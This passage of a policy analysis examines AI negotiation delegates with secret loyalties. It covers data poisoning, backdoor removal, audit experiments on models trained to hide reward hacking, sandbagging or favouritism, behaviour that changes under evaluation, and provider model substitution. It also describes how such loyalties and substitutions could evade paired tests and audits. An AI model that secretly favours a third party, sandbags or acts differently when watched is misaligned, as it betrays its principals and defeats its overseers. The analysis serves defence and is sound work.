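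Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could make models more willing to comply with dangerous requests. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that crude removal of hidden behaviour also weakened a model's refusals, because the behaviour and the refusals were related inside the model. When the defender has information about the trigger, the paper recommends a targeted edit to the weights over broad fine-tuning alone.

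Training a delegate to guard its principal's secrets could also encourage it to lie, but *Loyal Agents* found little sign of this. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of the replies the researchers checked, and the rates were similar before and after training.

The principal has to repeat the fine-tuning for each new base model. OpenAI's fine-tuned models stop working when the company retires the models they were built on. For example, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after about 16 months. The principal may be able to reuse the old examples to train a replacement, but will have to test its behaviour again.

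The training data also gives attackers a new target. An employee could alter the company's records, and counterparties write part of every negotiation in them. Checking the records in separate batches may not be enough, because *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones.

### Checks before and after training

Before fine-tuning, the principal should save a copy of the model and record its checksum. They should also keep some past negotiations out of the training data for testing. *Loyal Agents* reserved 1,041 of its 10,298 cases for this purpose. The principal should know who or what negotiated each deal in the training data and avoid relying on records from a single delegate.

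The tests should cover plausible beneficiaries, such as the model's developer, its main investors, interested governments and the counterparties the principal deals with most. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that such a list is finite, though testing each candidate thoroughly is expensive. For each candidate, the principal can write pairs of cases that differ only in whether the offer comes from the candidate or from a comparable company.

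The principal should keep these tests outside the provider's service, because a captured provider could read any tests it stored. Providers can also close their testing platforms. OpenAI scheduled its own, Evals, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

After fine-tuning, the principal should run the original and the new delegate on the same cases several times each, since their replies vary between runs. The principal can then compare the prices they agree to, how often they exceed their limits, and how accurately another model can estimate the reservation price from their messages. The principal should also compare abilities that the training didn't target, such as refusing improper requests and ignoring instructions hidden in a contract.

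If the original delegate pays a possible beneficiary $453 and similar sellers $450, while the retrained one pays them all $449, the training has probably removed the favouritism in those cases. If the retrained delegate pays the possible beneficiary $452 and the others $449, it bargains better but still favours that seller. If neither version favours anyone in the tests, the tests may have missed the signal or the beneficiary, and the principal would need a more thorough audit to check.

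## Can independent audits find a delegate that favours someone else?

An auditor can search a model for a hidden loyalty, stage test negotiations, or compare the terms delegates have reached in real negotiations. Searching the model could expose a loyalty before anyone loses money, but experiments with this method have had mixed results. Test and real negotiations give clearer evidence if the auditor knows whom to suspect and has enough cases.

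### Searching the model

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send the model messages and read its replies, while a white-box audit also allows access to the model's weights and training data. Banerjee and Aarne, whose report on tampering appeared earlier, consider both kinds underdeveloped.

Marks and colleagues ran an early test of such audits in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were marked, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams with different levels of access then searched for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. Three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that examining the model's internal activity could reveal the objective, whereas asking the model directly never did.

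One model with one objective is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

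The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22%, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain conversation.

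One of the 14 behaviours resembles that of a captured delegate. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary questions rarely exposed this. But when a tool made two models with this behaviour write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated staff from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

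Looking inside the model may have helped Marks and colleagues' teams more because they were people, while Haiku 4.5 is a small model that often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a tool pointed it to competitive programming, where the audited model was cheating, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to use such tools better, but they also warn that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because brief, targeted training leaves recognisable traces. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since an auditor who named ten possible beneficiaries of a captured delegate would have accused at least nine innocent parties if only one party benefited.

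False accusations were a serious problem in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues on models that deliberately underperform. A team of three or four people spent 160 hours of work on five models, two of which were hiding their abilities. They caught one, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than they could expect from tossing a coin. Measurements of internal activity correctly flagged one of the underperforming models but also raised false alarms about honest ones with odd, harmless habits. A provider wrongly accused of disloyalty could lose many clients before it cleared its name.

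Most of the models in these experiments had hidden habits or abilities rather than a loyalty to someone. Lamerton and Roger tested small models with a planted loyalty, and black-box audits largely failed to detect it. Detection rates were higher, but still low, when the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

### Is the list of suspects short enough?

An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary could test every plausible one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a loyalty to a specific party helps defenders, because they can check whether a model favours a particular company or government instead of searching for any strange aim it might have. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends starting with the most likely beneficiaries and comparing each with matched controls, which are similar parties that the model has no reason to favour. The controls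 matter because honest models sometimes give answers that look loyal.

In everyday commerce, the auditor can shorten the list of possible beneficiaries by considering who could profit from capture. In the earlier example, capturing a provider cost 1,000 units and each tilted bargain brought in 3, so the beneficiary would need at least 334 bargains to profit. This rules out almost everyone selling a used bicycle, but leaves large insurers, landlords and retailers. The auditor would also have to include parties who could profit from a few very large contracts, and governments with political motives.

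The auditor must also guess when the loyalty is active. A delegate might favour an insurer only in claims disputes, or only when the contract is above a certain value. If there are 50 suspects and 40 kinds of situation, and each combination takes 20 conversations to test, the audit needs 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive even for a moderately broad list. But at the earlier estimate of $1.20 for a complex agent task, 40,000 conversations would cost $48,000, which a large provider or regulator could easily pay. With 5,000 suspects the audit would cost $4.8 million, and the auditor would have to repeat it for each new version of the model.

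The short list is therefore most useful for finding loyalties that show up in ordinary negotiations with big, frequent counterparties. It helps much less when a loyalty depends on a private signal, because the auditor could name the right company and still never trigger the behaviour.

### The same bargain under another name

A paired test runs the same bargain twice and changes only the counterparty's identity. For example, the delegate buys a bicycle from the suspected beneficiary in one run and an identical bicycle from a seller with the same minimum price and way of haggling in the other. If it repeatedly pays about $453 to the suspect and $450 to the other seller, it favours the suspect. Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination in a similar way, by sending matching applications under different names. Booz Allen's trials of Chinese coding models, described earlier, also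 changed whom the user seemed to work for.

Anyone who can use the delegate can run such a test without access to its weights. The counterparty must behave consistently, or differences in its haggling will obscure the delegate's bias. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of test negotiations for personal agents, solves this with a counterparty that follows fixed rules. Its checks of how well the agent carries out its duties do not rely on another AI model as a judge, which an attacker could capture. The paper warns that reaching an agreement does not show that an agent represented its user faithfully.

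An honest delegate may have good reasons to treat two sellers differently. It may have learned during training that one honours refunds and the other often loses parcels. An auditor can reduce the effect of such differences by giving both sellers the same written guarantees and comparing the seller it suspects is being favoured with several similar companies. A delegate that pays every famous shop $453 and every obscure one $450 is probably paying for reputation, but if only one famous shop gets the extra $3, the auditor has reason to investigate.

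A test can also change too little. A delegate might recognise an insurer by more than its name, so if the test replaces only the name, the delegate could favour the insurer in both runs and the comparison would not reveal it. The test will also miss a loyalty that depends on a code phrase, because neither run will contain the phrase.

Models may also behave better when they notice a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) is about how agents negotiate differently when their user is present, so a test without the user's usual messages may also measure the wrong behaviour.

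An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real negotiations with the names changed. Running the tests through ordinary customers' accounts would also help, because a captured provider that recognised the auditor's account could make the delegate act honestly for that account.

### How many bargains reveal a tilt?

A captured delegate can behave perfectly in every test, but it must concede something in real bargains for the beneficiary to gain. An auditor can therefore look for bias in the results of those bargains. Honest delegates' results also vary, though, so a small bias is hard to distinguish from that variation.

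The number of bargains an auditor needs is roughly

n ≈ ((z₁ + z₂)σ / d)²

Here d is the tilt and σ is the standard deviation of honest results. The value of z₁ depends on the false alarm rate the auditor will accept, and is 1.645 for a 5% rate in a test that looks only for losses to the principal. The value of z₂ depends on how reliably the test should detect a real tilt, and is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detection.

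Suppose an honest delegate secures 50 units on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and a captured one gives away 3. The auditor then needs

n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) × 20 / 3)² ≈ 275 bargains

Averaging over 275 bargains reduces the random error to about 1.2 units, small enough for a loss of 3 units to stand out. Detecting a loss half that size would take four times as many bargains.

| Tilt, in units | Bargains needed if σ = 20 | Bargains needed if σ = 10 |
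|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2,470 | About 620 |
| 3 | About 275 | About 70 |
| 5 | About 100 | About 25 |
| 10 | About 25 | About 6 |

These figures hold only if the auditor already knows what an honest delegate would secure. If the auditor has to estimate this from bargains with other counterparties, they need about 550 bargains with the suspect and 550 with the others. When comparison bargains are plentiful, the number needed with the suspect falls back towards 275.

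The auditor also has to know which counterparty to examine. If the beneficiary takes part in 10% of a delegate's bargains and the auditor averages all the results, the average tilt is only 0.3 units, and detecting it would take about 27,500 bargains. Testing each counterparty separately avoids this dilution but produces more false alarms, two or three for every 50 honest counterparties. To cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 690 bargains with each counterparty instead of 275.

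The same formula shows the advantage of paired tests. Most of the variation between real bargains comes from differences in the goods, deadlines and people, which are identical in both runs of a pair. If repeated runs of one bargain have a standard deviation of only 4 units, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 5.7, and 22 pairs are enough to detect a tilt of 3. Checking 50 suspects with the stricter false-alarm rate would take 55 pairs each, or 5,500 runs in all. At $1.20 a run, that is $6,600 for one kind of situation.

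### Pooling results

A household that renews its insurance once a year would need 275 years to detect a tilt of 3 units. It could not count on noticing the tilt without a test, since participants in Project Deal missed much larger differences. A large company might have enough contracts with one supplier to detect such a tilt, but most other principals would have to pool their results. For example, 600 tenants of one landlord who all used the same provider would have more than enough leases between them.

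A pool needs a measure of how well each delegate did. The share of the surplus would be ideal, but calculating it requires both sides' reservation prices. A safer method is to predict a fair price from public information and have each principal report only how far the actual price was from the prediction. The auditor would then see that a tenant paid $12 more than expected, without learning how much more the tenant could have afforded.

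Even this information could be valuable to competitors. RealPage was sued over its use of rival landlords' confidential data, and a pool of competing buyers could raise similar concerns under competition law. An independent auditor would reduce the risk by keeping the individual reports private and announcing only whether a delegate had passed. The auditor would also need to compare bargains from the same place and time. If rents rise everywhere in June, 275 leases signed that month aren't 275 independent pieces of evidence against one landlord.

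Monitoring can discourage capture even if it never catches anyone, because avoiding detection makes capture less profitable. An attacker who knows about the monitoring can cut the tilt from 3 units to 1, so that the auditor needs nine times as many bargains to detect it, but this also cuts the beneficiary's income by two-thirds. In the earlier example, capturing the largest provider would then bring in 600 units instead of 1,800, which is less than its cost of 1,000.

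A merger, a peace agreement or a charter for a shared institution produces no such series of results. Paired tests may not work for these either. An auditor can change an insurer's name without changing the insurance, but replacing one religious community with another would change what both sides want and would accept. For bargains over values, auditors can do little beyond examining the model itself, cross-checking with rival models and having people read the proposed terms.

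### Is the audited model the one in use?

A captured provider could show auditors an honest model and give certain clients a different one, much as Crypto AG did with its machines. It could also replace the model the day after the audit.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes to prevent this with the kind of protected processor described earlier for attested hosting. The processor holds the provider's model and the auditor's tests and keeps each side from copying the other's material, so the provider cannot prepare the model for the questions and the auditor cannot steal the weights. It runs the tests and publishes signed results with fingerprints of the model and the test code. Later, each reply to a user comes with proof that the audited model produced it. The scheme has the hardware's weaknesses, and an auditor would still have to check any software and instructions around the model.

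Auditors without such hardware can compare a provider's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one reply from the provider and several from the copy for each prompt, and ranks the provider's reply among them. If the models are the same, the provider's reply is equally likely to take any rank. If its replies mostly rank near one end over many prompts, the models or their settings probably differ.

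*API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the text the provider returns. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how likely it was to produce each successive piece of the reply. Honest providers use different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and seldom document them. With a careless test, an auditor could mistake these settings for a different model.

Occasional substitution is the hardest to catch. If a provider used another model for a random 1% of requests, there would be a 37% chance that 100 test prompts would all reach the advertised one. The paper addresses providers that substitute a cheaper model to save money. A captured provider could instead switch models only when the beneficiary appeared in a request. Tests that never mentioned the beneficiary would then miss the substitution, however many the auditor ran.

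Both comparisons require the weights, so outsiders can use them only for open-weight models. For a closed model, someone inside the provider would have to keep the trusted copy and check it against the one clients receive.

### Auditors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently begun working inside two of the largest providers. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would do similar work there.

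| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers one training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with restricted staff interviews |
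| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has gained more control over publishing its assessments of Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of an internal document, although it removed nothing. Under the newer arrangement, METR publishes its own results. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how far they depended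 on the missing evidence. If a delegate were audited for capture on these terms, principals would learn the verdict but might have to trust it without seeing the key evidence.

Transluce's evaluators at OpenAI have less freedom. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that their access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI's safety committee will receive the full findings, including those the public cannot see.

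In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticises the narrow scope of the assessments, pointing out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to interview staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Staff interviews would be especially useful for finding capture, since an employee may notice an unexplained change to a model long before a test reveals it.

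Apollo Research's six evaluators can speak to approved employees, but can publish what they learn only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also let Apollo say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

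*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit. But if a delegate has been captured, its principals would keep losing money during the delay, and a manager involved in the capture would have time to remove the evidence.

As the organisations describe them, the five assessments mostly test whether a model deceives people or resists control for reasons of its own. None searches for loyalty to an outside party. Evaluators with access to training data and records of flagged behaviour could extend their work to cover capture, but they would need to add paired tests with plausible beneficiaries. They would also need protection from the company's leaders, who could be behind the capture and who currently decide what evaluators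 may see.

Providers could find it harder to stop audits that the law requires. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). How well the law protects against capture will depend on whether auditors look for secret loyalties and whether they check the models that clients actually use.

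### Who audits the auditors?

Few organisations can do this work. METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. This gives METR a rare chance to compare companies, but principals who spread their negotiations across those companies would still depend on one auditor.

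An auditor shared by several providers can miss the same problem in all of their models. Suppose a common cause has put the same loyalty into three providers' models, and any one audit has a 50% chance of finding it. Three auditors with unrelated methods would all miss it 12.5% of the time, while a single auditor using one method on all three models could miss it in every model as much as 50% of the time.

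Auditors can also be too close to the companies they examine. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company, but they don't cover social ties. That METR was willing to disclose the redactions in November is some evidence of independence, although disclosing limits is easier than accusing a friend of taking bribes.

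Auditors' tools can also depend on the provider being audited. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator ran on an Anthropic model, which was sensible for research but would be risky in an audit of Anthropic, because a captured model could fail to report its own provider's favouritism. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from sources independent of the systems they evaluate.

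More auditors would not help much if they all lacked reliable methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI systems even though nobody has settled how to measure whether a system might undermine human control. Nobody has settled how to measure secret loyalties either. Publishing the evidence from audits would let other researchers find mistakes, but details of the tests could help an attacker evade detection. One compromise is to publish the methods and past results while keeping the current test cases secret.

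A regulator could also test the auditors by giving each of them a mixture of honest models and models with planted loyalties, without saying which were which, and publishing how many each auditor classified correctly. Principals would then know how much weight to give a verdict. Suppose that 5% of delegates are captured, and that an auditor catches half of them and wrongly accuses 5% of the honest ones. A delegate that passed would still have a 2.7% chance of being captured, while one that failed would have about a 34% chance. Failing would justify a closer investigation, but most of the delegates that failed would be honest.

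## Which defences are worth their cost, and who would pay for them?

A principal whose delegate fails an audit may still be better off keeping it. In the last example, a delegate that failed had about a 34% chance of being captured. If a captured delegate gives away 3 units per bargain, the expected loss is about 1 unit per bargain, while a safe but weaker delegate might lose 2 units each time.

### The break-even rule

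Let p be the chance that the leading provider is captured, t the tilt, and c the loss from using a weaker delegate. Staying with the leading provider costs the principal p × t on average. If the alternative is completely safe, leaving costs c. The principal should therefore leave if

p × t > c

If c is 2 units and t is 3, the principal should leave only if p is above 67%. If t is 40 instead, the threshold falls to 5%.

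Real alternatives carry some risk too. If the alternative has its own chance of capture, q, leaving costs c + q × t, and the rule becomes

(p − q) × t > c

Only the difference in risk counts, so moving between two providers that each have a 5% risk is never worth any loss of ability. But switching from a delegate that failed the audit to one that passed would reduce the risk from 34% to 2.7%. If c is 2, the switch would be worthwhile for any tilt above about 6.4 units.

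The value of t should cover all the harm that capture could do, including a leaked reservation price, and c should cover any extra fees and the time it takes to teach a new delegate what the principal wants.

In Project Deal, buyers represented by Claude Haiku instead of Claude Opus lost $2.45 per item, which gives a rough estimate of c. With a 5% risk of capture, the tilt would have to exceed $49 to justify that loss, more than twice the average price of about $20. The leading models of two rival companies are probably closer in ability than Haiku and Opus. If the loss were only 25 cents, the tilt would have to exceed $5, which is still a quarter of the average price, and an attacker who wanted to avoid notice would probably take less.

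### Purchases, contracts and charters

The table applies the rule to bargains with different stakes. In every row, honest bargaining gives the principal 50 units and the weaker delegate loses 2 of them.

| Situation | Tilt, in units | Leave if p is above, with a safe alternative | Leave if p is above, when the alternative has a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine purchase | 3 | 67% | 69% |
| Large commercial contract | 10 | 20% | 22% |
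| Irreversible agreement | 40 | 5% | 7% |
| Irreversible agreement that proves worse than none | 150 | 1.3% | 3.3% |

For a routine purchase, a 5% risk of capture means an average loss of 0.15 units for the principal, so a defence is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. A price limit enforced by simple software meets this test, as does switching to another provider that is safer and almost as good. Running a private server costs too much for a purchase such as a bicycle.

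A large contract justifies spending more on defences. Suppose a manufacturer negotiates a supply contract with a surplus of $2 million, so that one unit is $20,000. A tilt of 10 units would cost it $200,000, so a 5% risk of one is an expected loss of $10,000. Switching to a weaker delegate would cost $40,000, so the manufacturer should keep the leading one and have another provider's delegate check the terms. If an honest checker catches half of all tilts, the chance of a successful tilt falls from 5% to about 2.6%, which saves $4,750 on average. That would exceed the cost of legal advice even if the manufacturer spent $1,000 on it for every contract. If the checker caught only one tilt in ten, the average saving would be $950, slightly less than the cost of the advice.

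It is less clear whether self-hosting is worth its cost. In the earlier example it reduced the risk from 5% to 2%, which would be worth $6,000 here. Renting enough chips for the largest open-weight model cost $1,440 a day, or $4,320 for a three-day negotiation. That leaves $1,680, which is less than a tenth of a unit, so self-hosting would be worthwhile only if the open-weight delegate bargained almost as well as the leading one. A company negotiating twenty such contracts at once could share the machine among them and so accept a larger loss from weaker bargaining on each.

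Suppose two religious communities negotiate a charter for a town they share, and neither can easily change it later. The communities are not dividing money, so units are only a rough guide. If one community would lose 40 units from a hidden clause, a 5% risk of capture is exactly at the threshold for leaving. But a bad charter could be worse for that community than no charter. If the loss were 150 units, it should leave at a 5% risk even though the alternative has a 2% risk.

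The rule may understate the danger in such a case. A company with a hundred contracts can average one bad result with the others, but the community has only one charter, so it may reasonably pay more than its expected loss to protect that charter. The chance of capture could also be higher than in ordinary commerce, because a government might think this one agreement is worth capturing a provider for.

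The communities can reduce t instead of changing provider. If the harm from a bad clause builds up evenly over 50 years, a mandatory review after five years could prevent nine-tenths of it, as long as someone notices the problem and the review can change the clause. They can also deny their delegates the power to sign, have several providers' models examine the draft, and let members debate it for months. Months of delay would be too long for a purchase but matter little for an agreement meant to last decades.

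### Why too few principals would leave

A principal who leaves the largest provider also protects the clients who stay, because capturing that provider becomes less profitable. Economists call this side effect an externality. The principal who leaves bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose the largest provider has 600 clients, a 5% risk of capture and a tilt of 3 units. A client who moves to a safe provider avoids an expected loss of 0.15 units. If the risk of capture is proportional to the number of clients, the move also lowers that risk by about 0.008 percentage points, which saves the 599 remaining clients another 0.15 units in total. The client will leave only if doing so costs less than 0.15 units, although the 600 clients as a group would benefit at any cost below 0.30.

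Clients have an even clearer reason to let others leave if attackers simply compare the prize with a fixed cost. In the example where capture cost 1,000 units, moving 267 clients to a new, fourth provider would make capture unprofitable. The largest provider would then have 333 clients, worth 999 units to an attacker, and none of the other three would be worth capturing either. If moving cost each client 0.2 units, the total cost would be about 53 units, while the original 600 clients would together avoid an expected loss of 90 units. But each client would do best to stay and let 267 others move, so there will be too little diversity if principals decide individually.

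More diversity is not always better. If each client lost 2 units by moving, the 267 clients would lose 534 units to save 90. By this measure, a government that pushed people towards much weaker delegates for everyday shopping would do more harm than good. The case for diversity is stronger where capture could change the result of a vote, because that result also binds people who chose their providers carefully.

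Some of what a departing principal loses goes to someone else. If a weaker delegate pays $2 more for a bicycle, the seller receives that $2, so society loses less than the buyer does. However, Anthropic found that people represented by Opus in Project Deal completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku, so weaker delegates also missed some worthwhile trades.

Leaving the provider of the strongest delegates may cost principals more if they leave first than if they leave together, because many of their counterparties would still have those delegates. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus, though part of the difference may come from the items involved.

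### Making it cheaper to leave

Governments can reduce c without telling anyone which delegate to use. Much of c may be the loss of what the old delegate had stored about its user. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and agents then traded books for them. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, against 50% by chance. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly.

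Suppose a new delegate loses 2 units, of which 1.5 come from not knowing the principal. If the principal could transfer the old delegate's records, this loss, c, would fall to 0.5 units. The threshold for leaving would drop from 67% to 17% with a tilt of 3 units, and from 5% to 1.25% with a tilt of 40 units.

The Autorité de la concurrence recommends this kind of portability, so that users can switch without losing significant information or functionality. It also urges large companies to let competing agents work with their other services. For shopping agents, it wants open standards developed through a transparent process that no dominant company controls.

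Its other proposals are mostly for regulators, who should check whether people can in practice choose an agent other than the one built into their devices, and examine how agents select and rank sellers. Developers should get fair access to the cloud marketplaces that distribute models, under the Digital Markets Act if necessary. The authority also wants better public information, stronger enforcement of consumer law and more technical study of agents. Examining how agents rank sellers could expose open favouritism, but a captured provider would not disclose whom it secretly favours.

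Portability makes leaks more likely because it gives the records to several providers. The same risk arises when a whole panel knows the reservation price. Shared standards can also become a common cause of failure. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) give the example of the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief. Anthropic released the protocol without built-in access control. Later versions added access control but left it optional, and developers have used it unevenly.

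*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) considers companies that build delegates on other firms' models. It proposes that model developers treat similar customers alike in price, speed and quality of service. Its main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant relied on Claude. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the start-up less than five days' notice before ending its direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing coding product.

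The draft law would ban charges for switching models or using several at once, which would help companies and public bodies that want to divide their negotiations among providers (multi-vendor procurement). A city that divided its supply contracts this way would get some of the benefit itself, because the contracts it still negotiated through the largest provider would become slightly safer. Taxpayers would bear any loss from using weaker delegates, while the provider's other clients would benefit without sharing that loss.

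A neutrality rule would protect less against capture itself. A provider that gave selected clients a disloyal model, as Crypto AG did with its machines, would probably break the rule. The draft also forbids any "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage" to a particular person, which a court might apply to a secret beneficiary. But someone would first have to discover the favouritism. A provider that gave every client the same captured model would be treating them equally.

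### A duty to be loyal

A law could require providers to be loyal to their clients instead of making it easier for clients to leave. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on both the developer of a model and the company that offers the agent, starting in fields such as finance and healthcare. The duty would apply only when the agent acts for a user and within the task the user has given it.

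The companies would have to disclose business relationships that could influence the agent. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harmed the users. They could use the data they collected only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to other uses. They would also need the user's consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

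Existing law doesn't clearly impose these obligations. Software cannot be an agent in the legal sense, and courts are unlikely to treat its provider as the user's agent because the user doesn't directly control what the provider does. American regulators have acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, but not yet over conflicts of interest in AI agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would make providers register with the Federal Trade Commission and ban them from benefiting at their users' expense.

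The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* announces a report in which Sally Hubbard reaches a similar conclusion, starting from concern about large technology companies. She argues that agents must either serve their users or make clear that they serve a corporation. She also calls for audits, protection against surveillance, and limits on dominant companies' power to shut out rivals.

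Disclosure alone would offer little protection. It helps only people who have the time and knowledge to judge the information and another provider to switch to, and even they may never see the offers their agent rejected. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users cannot see when an agent is disloyal and each loses little. A buyer who lost $3 on a bicycle, for example, would be unlikely to hire a lawyer. The brief therefore also recommends that companies report serious incidents to the FTC.

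A duty of loyalty would deter a provider's owners only if they thought someone might catch them. In the earlier example, capturing the largest provider yielded a profit of 800 units. If the penalty were 5,000 units, a 20% chance of being caught would make the expected penalty 1,000, which is more than the profit. A 5% chance would make it only 250, and capture would still be profitable. Independent audits, which some laws will soon require, would make the duty more effective by raising the chance of detection. The duty would add less against bribed employees and foreign spies, who are usually breaking the law already.

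A licence could put some of the burden of proof on the provider before it gains any clients. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that the Project Swap researchers compared AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients and pass a licensing exam. The researchers suggested that agents might need similar certification and a test of whether they had understood their client. Such an exam could include paired tests for favouritism, though it would miss the same things as any other audit.

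### When one provider serves both sides

A lawyer who uses one client's confidential information to help another breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the first client suffers no harm. If courts held AI providers to the same standard, a provider that served both a landlord and a tenant could not legally tell the landlord the most the tenant would pay, though a captured provider could still do so in secret.

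A stricter law could require the two sides to use different providers. In the market with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, 445 of 1,000 randomly matched bargains have the same provider on both sides, so one party to each would have to switch. If each switching party lost 2 units, the total loss would be 890. In the earlier delivery example, a captured provider took $5 from each side. At one unit per dollar and a 5% risk of capture, the law would prevent an expected loss of at most about 220 units. It would therefore do more harm than good for routine purchases, although it could be worthwhile for a large merger or a charter between communities.

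Keeping the two sides' information separate within one provider would cost less. The provider could store it on different protected machines, so that neither delegate nor any employee could read both reservation prices. But the delegates could still exchange hidden signals in their offers. The provider could also tell both parties that they both use it and let either bring in another company. The identity credentials that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would help by showing who operates each delegate, but they would also have to name the model's developer. Otherwise, two brands using the same model would look independent.

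In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. According to Colliander's account of that report, Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) adds that Anthropic is studying norms for negotiations between models. Anthropic declined to comment.

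Neither account mentions a plan to separate the two sides when Claude represents both. Claude represented everyone in Project Deal and Project Swap, which was reasonable for experiments among colleagues. If Anthropic offered such a market to the public, its commitment to fair outcomes could conflict with a client's interests. A tenant might want the lowest possible rent, while the provider preferred a compromise that satisfied both clients. A signed document could disclose this policy so that the tenant could choose a tougher delegate elsewhere.

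### The case for waiting

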